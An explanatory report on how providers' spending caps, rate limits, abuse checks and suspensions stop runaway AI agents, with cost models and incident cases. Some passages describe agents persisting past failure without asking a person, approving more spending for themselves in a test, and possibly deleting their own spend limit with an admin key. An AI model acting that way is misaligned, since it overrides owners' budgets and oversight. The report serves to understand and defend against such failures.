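# How Providers' Billing, Rate and Account Limits Stop Runaway AI Agents, and What Local Inference Removes

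## What is a runaway agent, and which provider controls can stop one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug or sorting a mailbox, usually without a person approving each step. Most agents send text over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. They do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. Providers usually charge API customers for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

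A runaway agent keeps making calls or spawning work beyond what its owner wanted, though the owner meant no harm. The owner may be asleep when this happens, and then a provider control often stops the agent: a monthly spending cap, a limit on requests per minute, an abuse check, or account suspension. Providers built most of these controls for their own reasons. An owner who runs the model on a machine at home or in the office has none of them, and each extra call costs almost nothing.

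### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program combines the user's request with standing instructions into a text prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

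Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". It describes an agent as a loop in which the application runs a tool and sends a new request whenever the model's reply ends in a tool call. Every step is therefore a separate request, which the provider can count, price and refuse. The basic loop has no step limit, so it continues until the model replies without a tool call. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Each request includes the history of the earlier ones, so later requests are larger.

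Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, where a single request can trigger several rounds of searching. Anthropic caps the number of rounds. When the loop reaches the cap, the response marks the turn as paused, and the owner's program can resend the conversation to continue. If the program does this automatically, the cap only pauses the loop.

### What counts as a runaway

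Long loops are normal in agent software, so length alone does not make an agent a runaway. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower failure, the infinite agentic loop, in which a path in the program repeatedly triggers model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. In one example, a loop in the open-source project bisheng calls the model again whenever the model requests a web search, and adds each exchange to the message history. Its stopping condition is not effective because it depends entirely on the model's output. The code sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit.

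Their scanner, which reads source code without running it, covered 6,549 agent projects. Manual review confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them, and 65 of the 68 could run up API costs without limit. These are defects in code, and Hou and colleagues did not observe any of them causing a runaway in use, so the share of affected projects, less than one per cent, does not measure how often agents run away. The scanner also looks only for loops with no bound in their structure, and misses agents that repeat steps because they have misunderstood the task. An agent capped at 500 steps would pass the scan, but an owner who expected to pay for five could still consider it a runaway.

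In misuse, unlike in a runaway, the user wants the harmful result, but the traffic can look much the same. A flood of requests may come from an attacker or from a retry loop that resends the same question whenever it fails to parse the answer. Hou and colleagues also found a loop of this kind, in a project called LiteRAG. A meter counts requests regardless of intent, so a control meant to stop abuse can also stop an accidental flood.

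A runaway also differs from a single bad action because it does harm by volume, whether by spending money, using up capacity or repeating the same side effect many times. An agent that deletes the wrong database does its damage in one step, for perhaps a few cents, without reaching any spending or request limit.

### The four provider controls

Software engineers borrowed the name "circuit breaker" from the electrical switch. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea. A program wraps its calls to a remote service in an object that counts failures, and past a set number the object immediately returns an error instead of making the call. A provider-side circuit breaker, or provider control, is any provider mechanism that slows or cuts off an account's model calls, whatever the mechanism's purpose.

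Provider controls only partly resemble the circuit breaker in Fowler's article. His breaker runs on the caller's side and trips on failures, and in his example code each success resets the count to zero. A runaway agent's calls to the model mostly succeed, so such a breaker would let it continue. Provider controls run on the provider's side and mostly count use. They are also separate from the step limits in many agent toolkits, such as the maximum number of turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The agent's owner controls those limits, and Hou and colleagues point out that developers sometimes omit them or put them in the wrong place.

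The most direct provider control is a spending limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notice while calls continue, from a hard spending limit, at which OpenAI refuses further calls. The customer sets both, and OpenAI also assigns each organisation a monthly ceiling. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Anthropic also sets a monthly ceiling for customers on its standard tiers and lets them set a lower one.

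Rate limits cap requests or tokens per unit of time. Both companies also limit how quickly an account's use can grow, so they can refuse requests during a sudden burst even when the account is under its ordinary cap.

Abuse detection examines what requests contain. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, programs that sort requests by level of risk. An organisation whose requests are repeatedly rated high-risk gets an error and a warning email. OpenAI can also temporarily withdraw an organisation's access to certain models when its traffic looks like hacking. For the Gemini models, Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes manual checks and automated scans for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.

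Suspension closes the account altogether. According to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic can suspend accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service or being opened from an unsupported location. The same page mentions organisations on hold for "unusual activity", which it does not define. OpenAI's grounds also include signs that someone else has taken over the account and failure to complete an identity check.

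When one of these controls blocks a request, the agent gets an error instead of an answer. The errors carry standard web codes, where 429 means "too many requests" and 400 means "bad request". Anthropic documents how they appear in Claude Code, its coding agent.

| Control | What it measures | Why the provider built it | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Money spent in the calendar month | To let customers cap their bills; at Anthropic, also to limit misuse and overspending | OpenAI: error 429. Anthropic: error 429 at the company's own cap, usually 400 at a limit the customer set |
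| Rate limits | Requests and tokens per minute or day, and how fast they rise | To prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and manage load | Error 429, often with a number of seconds to wait |
| Abuse detection | The content of requests, scored for risk or checked against policy | To enforce usage policies and block dangerous uses | An error, such as the code "cyber_policy" at OpenAI; warnings go to the owner |
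| Account suspension | The account's record: violations, signs of a takeover, failed identity checks | To remove customers who break the rules and protect hijacked accounts | At Anthropic, error 400: "This organization has been disabled" |

Only spending limits and rate limits respond to volume, which is what makes an agent a runaway. Abuse detection and suspension will catch a runaway agent if its traffic happens to resemble something else, such as an attack or the use of a stolen key. They can also stop an agent that is not running away. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes a developer who was passing error messages by hand between two copies of Claude, one of which wrote instructions for the other, when his session returned the "disabled" error from the table. He suspected that the instructions had looked like an attempt to hijack a model, but by his account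 Anthropic refunded his subscription and never gave a reason.

None of the four controls is tied to a particular agent. OpenAI sets rate limits for organisations and projects, and Anthropic sets them for organisations, so an agent stuck in a loop uses up an allowance it shares with the rest of the company. Anthropic lets customers divide an organisation into workspaces with lower limits, partly so that overuse in one does not leave too little for the others.

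### How much of the protection is incidental

A control gives incidental protection when it guards against accidents even though the provider built it for another purpose. OpenAI's rate limits are an example. OpenAI gives three reasons for them: to stop a malicious actor from flooding the service, to keep one heavy user from slowing it down for everyone else, and to manage the total load on its servers. Limiting the agent owner's bill is not one of the reasons, but the limits still apply to a looping agent because it is a heavy user and adds to the load.

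Anthropic's reasons for its limits are more mixed. It introduces them as a way to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and describes the lower starting limits for new customers as a guard against fraud and abuse. On the same page, it says the limits are also there "to reduce unintentional overspend" and to share resources fairly. An agent that loops all night is a clear case of unintentional overspending, so this protection is at least partly intended.

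It is hard to say how much we can infer from that phrase. The limits rise automatically as a customer builds up a history of use. This makes sense as a measure against fraud, since customers with long records are less likely to be fraudsters, but a long record does not make a customer's agent less likely to loop. Accidents therefore seem to us to have been a secondary concern when providers set the limits, although bigger customers can arguably better afford one.

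A hard spending limit set by the customer is designed specifically to cap the bill. OpenAI also has a control aimed at accidents by agents. It can issue safety alerts for "potentially unintended" data access, data transfer or destructive activity, and each alert records whether the company registered a block on the request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists "misalignment monitoring" among its safeguards. Apart from a catch-all "other", the alert categories describe single bad actions rather than repetition or cost.

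So spending limits protect against runaways largely by design, rate limits mostly as a side effect, and abuse detection and suspension almost entirely by chance. Providers set incidental controls to deal with their own problems, so a runaway may be serious for its owner but too small to trigger them. Owners who never chose this protection also may not notice when they give it up.

### Three ways to host the model

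Whether any of these controls exists depends on who runs the model. Bolin notes that the address Codex sends its requests to is configurable, so the same agent can work with any server that accepts the same format. If the owner changes that address, the agent's loop stays the same, but a different party, or nobody, counts the requests.

In the first arrangement, the developer keeps a proprietary model to itself and sells access through an API, and all four controls can apply. Sometimes a second company provides the access. Google Cloud, for example, offers models from other developers, including Anthropic, and for some of these both Google and the developer run automated checks on logged prompts. Google staff may review flagged prompts, and a customer who does not deal with the problem can lose access to Google Cloud services.

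The second is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, accessed through a hosting company's API. The model's developer may not handle any of the requests, but the hosting company is still a provider. It issues the key, sends the bill and shares its machines among many customers, so it has the same reasons as any other provider to limit spending and request rates. Its content rules may be stricter or looser.

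Only running an open-weight model on the owner's own hardware, known as local inference or self-hosting, removes all four controls together. There is no account that an outside company could suspend and no bill per token, though the hardware still limits speed. A rented server is a borderline case because the hosting company can switch the machine off for non-payment, but it typically charges by the hour and does not count model calls.

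Hosting also changes the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more model call, excluding what the owner has already paid for hardware or a subscription. A metered API charges for every call, while a call on the owner's own machine costs little more than the electricity. Extra calls within a flat-rate subscription cost the user nothing, but the provider can still limit them. Anthropic, for example, blocks further Claude Code requests once the plan's rolling allowance runs out, until it resets or the user buys more. A self-hosted agent has no such allowance.

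## How do agents run away, and how fast do the costs grow?

Most runaway agents retry a step that keeps failing, send an ever longer history to the model, start other agents, or trade replies with another agent in a loop. These problems often occur together, and the costs can build up over several days or within an hour.

### Retrying a failed step

When a tool fails, the model receives the error message instead of a result and usually tries again. Owners generally want this, because many failures are temporary, such as a busy website, or easy to correct, such as a misspelt file name. Retrying becomes a runaway when no further attempt can succeed. The model may change the command slightly each time, and the basic loop runs each attempt without checking how many came before it.

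Ordinary code around the agent can retry too, which multiplies the attempts. If an agent takes 10 steps to give up on a task and the surrounding code restarts the task five times, the owner pays for six runs, or 60 steps.

One expensive example comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, and is recounted in Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). An international financial company was using an agent to sort out discrepancies in its accounts. The agent hit a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping or asking a person. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, with no attacker involved. It also disrupted live transactions,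 because the company had given it direct write access to its billing databases. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covered the Mandiant report for the trade press.

These figures imply averages of at least 250 calls and about $833 a minute. At that rate, an owner who noticed after ten minutes would already have spent more than $8,000. The bill works out to about $3.33 a call.

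Both rates are high for one agent stuck on one record. Model calls often take several seconds. At five seconds each, an agent that waited for every answer before asking again could make only 12 calls a minute, and reaching 250 would take about 20 calls running at once. Churchill's description of each attempt as "another burst of paid calls" is consistent with that. The high price per call could reflect very long prompts, an expensive model, or charges for other cloud services. Churchill does not break down the bill, so it is unclear how much of the $50,000 a cap on model spending would have covered.

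### Re-sending a growing history

An average also hides any change in cost per call during the run. Each request includes the whole history, so later steps usually cost more than the first.

Suppose a run starts with c tokens of context, made up of the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. Each step then adds d tokens, mainly the model's tool call and the tool's output. The first request contains c tokens, the second c + d, the third c + 2d, and the nth c + (n − 1)d. Adding up all n requests gives the total input:

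nc + d(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. The table shows the results for a run that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. The last column includes a discount on repeated text.

| Steps | Tokens in the last request | Total tokens read | Equivalent at full price, if repeated text costs a tenth |
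|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19,000 | 145,000 | 31,600 |
| 50 | 59,000 | 1.73 million | 226,000 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 5.95 million | 693,000 |
| 200 | 209,000 | 21.9 million | 2.38 million |

After 100 steps the history is 109,000 tokens, but the model has processed 5.95 million tokens in total, about 55 times as many. Doubling the run to 200 steps multiplies the input by about 3.7. At an assumed $3 per million tokens with no discount, the first 100 steps cost about $18 and the next 100 about $48. An owner who projects the bill in a straight line from early in the run will therefore underestimate it.

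The formula applies when every step adds the same amount. In practice, one large tool output can dominate the cost because the provider bills for it again at every later step. If an agent opens a 50,000-token log file at step 10 of a 200-step run, the file's contents are sent in 190 more requests, adding 9.5 million tokens. The formula also excludes the text the model writes, which usually costs more per token but does not compound in this way.

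Providers slow the growth in cost with prompt caching. The provider stores its computation on the start of a prompt, reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, and charges a lower rate for the repeated part. This suits agents well because each request normally repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Discounts vary by provider and model, and some providers charge extra for storing the text. With repeated text at a tenth of the normal price and no storage charge, as in the table, caching cuts the input cost of a 100-step run by 88 per cent.

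Even with the discount, cost still grows faster than the number of steps, so 200 steps cost 3.4 times as much as 100. Stored results expire after a time without use, and a change near the start of the prompt makes everything after it count as new. A fast loop that only adds to the end of its history therefore tends to keep the discount, while an agent that waits a long time between attempts or rewrites its earlier messages can lose it.

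A model's context window, the largest amount of text it can handle in one request, limits how much the cost of a step can grow. Many agents compact their history as they approach this limit, by asking the model for a summary and continuing from that. The cost of each step then rises and falls but stays below a maximum, so the total grows roughly in line with the number of steps.

Compaction can itself get stuck in a loop. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of cost overruns in agent software, includes two reports of this in Claude Code. In one, the user spent $235 in four days, or about four cents a minute. The other report's activity log contains references to at least ten similar complaints from August to December 2025.

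Some developers accept a growing history on purpose. A maintainer of smolagents, a toolkit for building agents, told users that the team had decided not to shorten the record of earlier steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors". The concern seems reasonable, since an agent that has lost part of its record may repeat work or act on wrong assumptions about what it has done. Other cases are faults. In Mastra, another toolkit, a component meant to limit tokens did not run on every pass through the loop. A different Mastra component, which observes the agent's work, used up to two million tokens in a single model call.

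### Starting other agents, and answering them

Many agent programs let an agent hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own prompt and loop. This can save tokens, because the sub-agent does not need the parent's whole history. Delegation becomes a runaway if the parent keeps delegating the same work, or if the sub-agents delegate in turn. If every agent starts five others, down to four levels below the first, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens each, they read about 7.8 million tokens in their first steps alone.

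A long history makes each call more expensive, and delegating to sub-agents increases the number of calls. Sub-agents can also work at the same time, so spending rises faster and a person has less time to notice.

Delegation can also defeat a budget check in the owner's own program. Suppose $1 remains in the budget and ten sub-agents each try to make a 50-cent call. If the program checks the balance for all ten before recording any spending, every check passes and the sub-agents spend $5. Programmers call this a race condition. Khan reproduced one while testing budget software and links it to the catalogue's entries on delegation.

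Two agents can also keep each other running without either delegating anything. If each treats the other's messages as needing a reply, even an exchange of thanks can continue indefinitely. Galileo Research (2026) summarises a fourteen-day study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents, two of which fell into a conversation loop. Some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the study is better evidence that such loops are possible than that they arise by accident.

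A limit on steps per request may not catch a loop like this, because each agent finishes its turn normally and the other agent's reply then counts as a new request. Both agents also keep the conversation in their histories, so the owner pays for its growth twice.

### What the public record contains

Khan's catalogue gives some idea of which mechanisms cause trouble in practice. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users publicly report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Each also had either a setting for budgets, costs or tokens, or an issue whose title mentioned a cost overrun. The search terms included "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

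Khan kept 110 of 167 candidates. An entry qualified if it reported a financial loss or a multiplication of token use, described how the failure happened, or had a maintainer's acknowledgment of the wider problem. Khan classes 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. The rest are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

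Khan then grouped all 110 entries, and not only the 63 incidents, by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

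Retry loops are the largest group. Together with growing context and delegation, they make up 51 entries, a little under half. Another 40 entries concern poor visibility, missing budget features and dropped settings, which mostly explain why nobody noticed or limited the spending rather than why the agent kept going.

The ranking is shaky, however. Retry loops lead the next group by only five entries, and a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the original grouping (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Khan calls the grouping exploratory and notes that growing context is also a secondary effect in some of the retry and delegation cases. Careful readers could easily classify those cases differently.

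Agreement was much higher, at 0.837, on a simpler set of labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. This gives only limited support to the count of 63, which Khan acknowledges comes from a separate editorial grouping. The catalogue itself labels 82 of the 110 entries as bugs. The quoted reports are good evidence that overruns recur across independently developed projects, but the exact count deserves less weight.

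The catalogue also cannot be used to estimate what share of agents or runs overspend. Khan chose projects partly because they already showed signs of budget trouble, so the search was likely to find overruns, and there is no count of the runs that went well. Companies that build agents for their own use may never report failures publicly, and Khan's largest highlighted loss, about $2,150 for one user, is far below the bill in the Mandiant case. Khan is open about this and makes no claim about how common overruns are.

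As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost complaints and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. Only one person coded this sample, and many entries are based on just a title and first comment. The result is also a share of projects, not runs, so a project with one complaint among thousands of users counts as much as one that fails every day.

Developers often fixed the reported bugs quickly, sometimes on the same day. Khan found no case of anyone preventing an overrun before it cost a user money, although a collection of complaints would be unlikely to contain one.

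### Finding loops before they run

The scanner that Hou and colleagues built looks for missing limits in the source code, so it does not depend on complaints. It first translates a project's Python code into a common description of its loops, model calls, additions to the message history, limits and exits. This description has to include the agent framework's behaviour, because a developer may define a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it, so that no loop appears in the developer's own code. The scanner supports eight frameworks.

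The scanner then links these elements into a graph and searches for paths that lead back to their starting point. For each path, it checks whether the repetition can reach a costly action, such as a model call, or one that adds to the stored history. It also checks whether a limit covers the whole path and what determines whether the loop continues.

Finding a limit or an exit near a loop does not prove that the loop will stop. In the bisheng project's web-search loop, a "break" command ends only the inner loop that handles the tool calls, and the outer loop can keep calling the model.

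The scanner reported 74 potential failures, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of them by hand, so its precision (the share of warnings that were right) was 91.9 per cent. Precision does not account for defects the scanner missed, so 68 is best read as a minimum for the projects it covered.

Hou and colleagues mainly consider how an attacker could exploit such a loop, for instance by submitting a document that keeps the agent retrying. A merely damaged document could have the same effect, much as one bad record did in the Mandiant case.

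### Whether agents see an overrun coming

An agent that could tell it was about to overspend could stop or ask its owner what to do. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The models worked on a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, real software faults and a simulated warehouse.

The researchers first ran each model without a budget and recorded the cost of every step. They then replayed the recording up to each step and prompted the same model to estimate how much more it would need. The model could give a range or label the task impossible. Collecting the estimates afterwards kept their cost separate from the cost of the task.

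In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Even the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, gave a range that contained the true figure only about half the time. A model's success at a task did not reliably predict how well it estimated the cost. On the search questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more accurate ranges.

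For runaways, the timing of the warnings matters more than the accuracy of the ranges. In runs that failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60 per cent of the budget. Lin and colleagues report that the warnings came only in the final fifth.

Even so, stopping a run when the model flagged it as impossible saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs. A warning in the final fifth of a run could not save that much, so some of the useful warnings presumably came earlier. Stopping runs this way also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

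After training on examples, the small model Qwen-7B predicted whether a task was feasible with about 90 per cent accuracy, up from 25.5 per cent. Its cost estimates remained weak. Even after further training, its estimated ranges contained the true figure at most 47 per cent of the time.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a real runaway agent. Some of the tasks were very small, capped at 2,500 tokens for the puzzle and 3,500 for the searches, and failing a puzzle is different from looping all night. The researchers also asked for an estimate at every step. The basic agent loop includes no such request, so even a model that could estimate well would continue until something else stopped it.

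## How do spending limits stop a runaway, and how much is spent first?

Agents are poor at predicting their own costs, so something outside the agent usually has to stop a runaway. A spending limit is the most suitable of the four provider controls because it measures money directly. But the provider has to price each call and add it to a running total before the limit can take effect, and the agent keeps spending in the meantime.

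### Alerts, hard limits, provider caps and prepaid credit

A spend alert helps only if somebody reads it in time and switches the agent off, which is unlikely overnight. Letting the agent decide whether to stop is a poor substitute. Ramp Labs made a coding agent choose between extending and halting its run at a token limit. When approval was the default, the agent approved more spending 97 per cent of the time.

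A hard spending limit works even when nobody is watching. So does a provider cap, but the provider sets the amount, usually from the customer's payment history, and applies it even to customers who have never considered a budget. With prepaid credit, the provider stops answering requests when the balance reaches zero, so the balance acts as a hard limit unless something refills it.

The table shows what happens at each kind of limit, as of December 2026.

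| Limit | What the agent receives | When access resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Spend alert, any provider | Nothing; the owner gets a notice | Access never stops |
| Customer's hard limit, OpenAI | Error 429, with a code naming the organisation's or the project's spend limit | Next monthly cycle, or after the customer raises or removes the limit |
| Customer's limit, Anthropic | Usually error 400, with the date when access resumes | On that date, or after the customer raises or removes the limit |
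| Customer's spend cap budget, Google Cloud | New requests blocked | Start of the next month, or after the customer lifts the cap; recovery can take up to an hour |
| Provider's cap, OpenAI | Error code "organization_usage_limit_exceeded" | Next month, or after OpenAI approves a higher limit |
| Provider's cap, Anthropic | Error 429, with no suggested waiting time | Midnight UTC on the first of the month, or after a move to a higher tier |
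| Provider's cap, Google | Gemini API paused for every project on the billing account | First of the next month, or after Google grants an increase |
| Prepaid credit, OpenAI | Error code "credit_balance_exhausted" | After the customer adds credit |
| Prepaid credit, Google | Error 429, "Your prepayment credits are depleted" | After Google confirms a new purchase |

Most of these limits reset each calendar month, so the length of the stop depends on the date. A limit reached on 2 March blocks the agent for about four weeks, but one reached on 31 March may block it for only a few hours. If nobody has fixed the loop before the reset, the agent can start spending the new month's allowance.

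A hard limit also works only while nobody removes it. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a command that lets any program with an administrator's key delete an organisation's limit. An agent with such a key could delete the limit while trying to clear an error, so the owner should keep the key away from the agent.

### What the providers currently offer

Anthropic caps monthly API spending at $500 on its Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. Customers on the Custom tier have no monthly cap and arrange their limits with an account team. The cap is 200 times higher on Scale than on Build, so a growing company that relies on it can lose most of its protection when it moves up.

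A lower spending limit a customer sets on the default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. An organisation-wide limit applies to that usage, so it is safer for customers worried about agents.

OpenAI's monthly spend limit stops spending only if the customer also switches on "Enforce a hard limit". Even then, OpenAI warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous" and that spending can "slightly exceed" the limit, but it doesn't say by how many minutes or dollars.

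Google's *Billing* lists monthly caps for its Gemini models of $250 on Tier 1, $2,000 on Tier 2 and $20,000 to $100,000 or more on Tier 3. Each cap applies to the combined spending of all projects on a billing account. Customers can also cap each project in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, but billing data can arrive up to about ten minutes late. Stephen and Babar, who announced the project caps in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (2026), state that users are responsible for what they spend during that delay. Google also warns that batch jobs and agent sessions can run past a project's cap, and runaways are often long agent sessions.

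Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a second version of this limit, a cap on one service within one project, which is also available for some services that do not run models. Google Cloud emails the owner at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the budget, then blocks new requests and lets those already in progress finish. The cap acts on costs estimated at list prices, because actual costs can take more than a day to appear in billing reports. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promised that the caps would trigger "within minutes" and named an infinite loop among the problems they were designed for.

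If the owner lifts this cap by hand, it will not trigger again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. An owner who lifts it to restore service before finding the agent's loop could therefore have no cap until the first of the next month.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has long offered budgets that work mainly as alerts. AWS updates the data behind them up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Customers can attach an automatic action, such as blocking the creation of new resources, but it depends on the same late data. AWS warns that spending can pass the threshold before the notice goes out.

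In September 2026 AWS also introduced a monthly spend limit that pauses a whole project, although only some customers can use it so far. According to AWS, the limit must be at least $20, or more if the customer's likely spending is higher. An optional control pauses the most expensive resources about four days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit. That could catch an agent that wastes a few dollars a day, but not one that spends the month's allowance in an hour.

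### How much gets through

Overshoot is the spending that gets through after a limit is reached and before the provider enforces it. Suppose that the limit is C dollars, that the provider takes d minutes to enforce it, and that the agent spends at most r dollars a minute during those minutes. Then, within one billing month:

loss ≤ C + r × d

The loss can be smaller, because ordinary use earlier in the month may already have used part of C. The rate r must be the rate when the limit trips, which can be well above the average so far in a run with a growing history.

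In the Mandiant case, an agent spent about $833 a minute. At that rate, it would reach a $500 limit in about 36 seconds. A ten-minute delay would then let through about another $8,300, for a total of roughly $8,800. That is nearly 18 times the limit, though much less than the $50,000 the company actually lost.

The next table applies the same rate and assumed ten-minute delay to the providers' own caps. Google gives that delay for its project caps, but Anthropic's *Rate limits* does not specify one, so the last column shows only what a ten-minute delay would cost.

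| Provider cap | Time to reach it at $833 a minute | Total after a ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google Tier 1, $250 | 18 seconds | $8,600 |
| Anthropic Start, $500 | 36 seconds | $8,800 |
| Anthropic Build, $1,000 | 72 seconds | $9,300 |
| Google Tier 2, $2,000 | 2.4 minutes | $10,300 |
| Google Tier 3, $20,000 | 24 minutes | $28,300 |
| Google Tier 3, $100,000 | 2 hours | $108,300 |
| Anthropic Scale, $200,000 | 4 hours | $208,300 |

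The Mandiant run lasted less than an hour, so it would have ended before reaching either of the two highest caps. Total spending hardly differs among the four lowest caps, because the agent spends almost all the money during the delay. Lowering the cap from $1,000 to $250 saves $750, while cutting the delay from ten minutes to one saves about $7,500.

A slow runaway is different because the amount spent depends almost entirely on the size of the limit. One user in Khan's catalogue lost $235 over four days, or about four cents a minute, so a ten-minute delay costs only 41 cents. A $500 cap would not have stopped that run, but a $50 cap would have stopped it within a day.

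The overshoot is larger than the limit itself when the spending rate exceeds C/d, the limit divided by the delay. With a $500 limit and a ten-minute delay, that rate is $50 a minute. Google Cloud advises customers to set their budget slightly below the most they can afford, but a fast runaway requires a much larger margin. At the Mandiant rate, an owner who could afford to lose $10,000 would have to set the limit at about $1,700. No limit would be low enough for an owner who could afford to lose only $5,000, because the overshoot alone would exceed that amount. That owner would need a shorter delay or a lower ceiling on the spending rate, such as a per-minute limit.

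Requests already in progress add a little more to the spending. If the Mandiant agent had about 20 calls running at once, at $3.33 each, letting them finish would have cost about $67.

Charges can also build up very quickly on an ordinary customer's account. In The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, Rod Danan, who runs an interview-preparation company, said he watched another $5,000 in charges arrive within five minutes. Providers may charge a card in lumps, so the account was not necessarily using $1,000 a minute. His total reached $10,138 in about half an hour, an average of about $340 a minute. Somebody else was using his account, so this was not a runaway.

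### Ceilings that rise

The formula assumes that C stays fixed, but it can change. AIChief's *No One's Mastered AI Security*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, follows up on The Register's reporting about Danan and Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney. Fonseka believed he had a $250 cap and woke up to charges of about A$17,000. Neither man knew that Google had automatically moved his account to a higher billing tier, with a ceiling of up to $100,000.

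Google refunded both men after The Register's first report, according to *Google reimburses Register sources who were victims of API fraud* (15 May 2026). Google told The Register that it had no plans to change the upgrades, because it prioritised preventing outages over customers' stated budgets. Both bills came from unauthorised use, but an upgrade also raises the amount a looping agent can spend.

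Under Google's published criteria, a runaway agent might raise its own limit by spending enough to move the account to a higher tier. An account qualifies for Tier 2 once it has paid $100 and three days have passed since its first payment. Tier 3 requires $1,000 and thirty days. Upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes.

An agent might start looping on an account that is several months old, has paid $90 in total and automatically buys $100 of credit whenever its balance runs low. The first purchase would qualify the account for Tier 2 and the tenth for Tier 3, so an agent spending at a moderate pace might never reach the $250 or $2,000 cap. This is an inference from the rules, and the reported cases do not document such a sequence. Stephen and Babar describe a project cap as independent of the tier, so it would avoid this problem.

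Automatic purchases of this kind also remove the protection that prepaid credit gives. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a Fortune story about Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio. Jenkins had given an agent a prepaid balance that was refilled with another $1,000 from his card each time it ran out. He later found that the agent had used about $1,000 of tokens over a weekend.

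Spending $1,000 over 48 hours averages about 35 cents a minute, so a hard limit that took effect ten minutes late would have allowed only about $3.50 in extra spending. But the balance was set to refill. Jenkins was relaxed about the bill and considered the efficiency worth an occasional surprise, so he may not have called this a runaway.

Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, and it also lets customers set a monthly top-up limit. With that limit, the most a runaway agent can spend is roughly the existing balance, plus the monthly limit, plus the overshoot. Without it, the agent can spend until it reaches a project or tier cap, or until the card fails.

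### Prepaid accounts that go into debt

Prepaid credit does not always cap spending at the amount the customer has paid. Google acknowledges that a balance can fall below zero when its systems are slow to cut off usage, and it deducts the debt from the customer's next purchase. In *Negative Credit Balance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant points to a similar warning in OpenAI's help article on prepaid billing.

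In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), posted on OpenAI's forum on 24 April 2026, a software engineer describes running an agent called OpenClaw on a rented server with $5 of prepaid credit. After the credit ran out, the account's activity file recorded more than 23 million further tokens, and the balance fell to minus $563.88. The engineer quotes a support representative as saying that prepaid credits "do not always function as an immediate hard stop in real time".

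A single agent could produce these numbers. If each request contained 100,000 tokens of history, 23 million tokens would be about 230 requests. At one request every five to ten seconds, that would take 20 to 40 minutes, so either the delay would have to be longer than the ten minutes Google describes, or the agent would have to run several calls at once. The price is about $25 per million tokens, which seems high for an agent that mostly re-reads its own history at a discount, though an expensive model could explain it.

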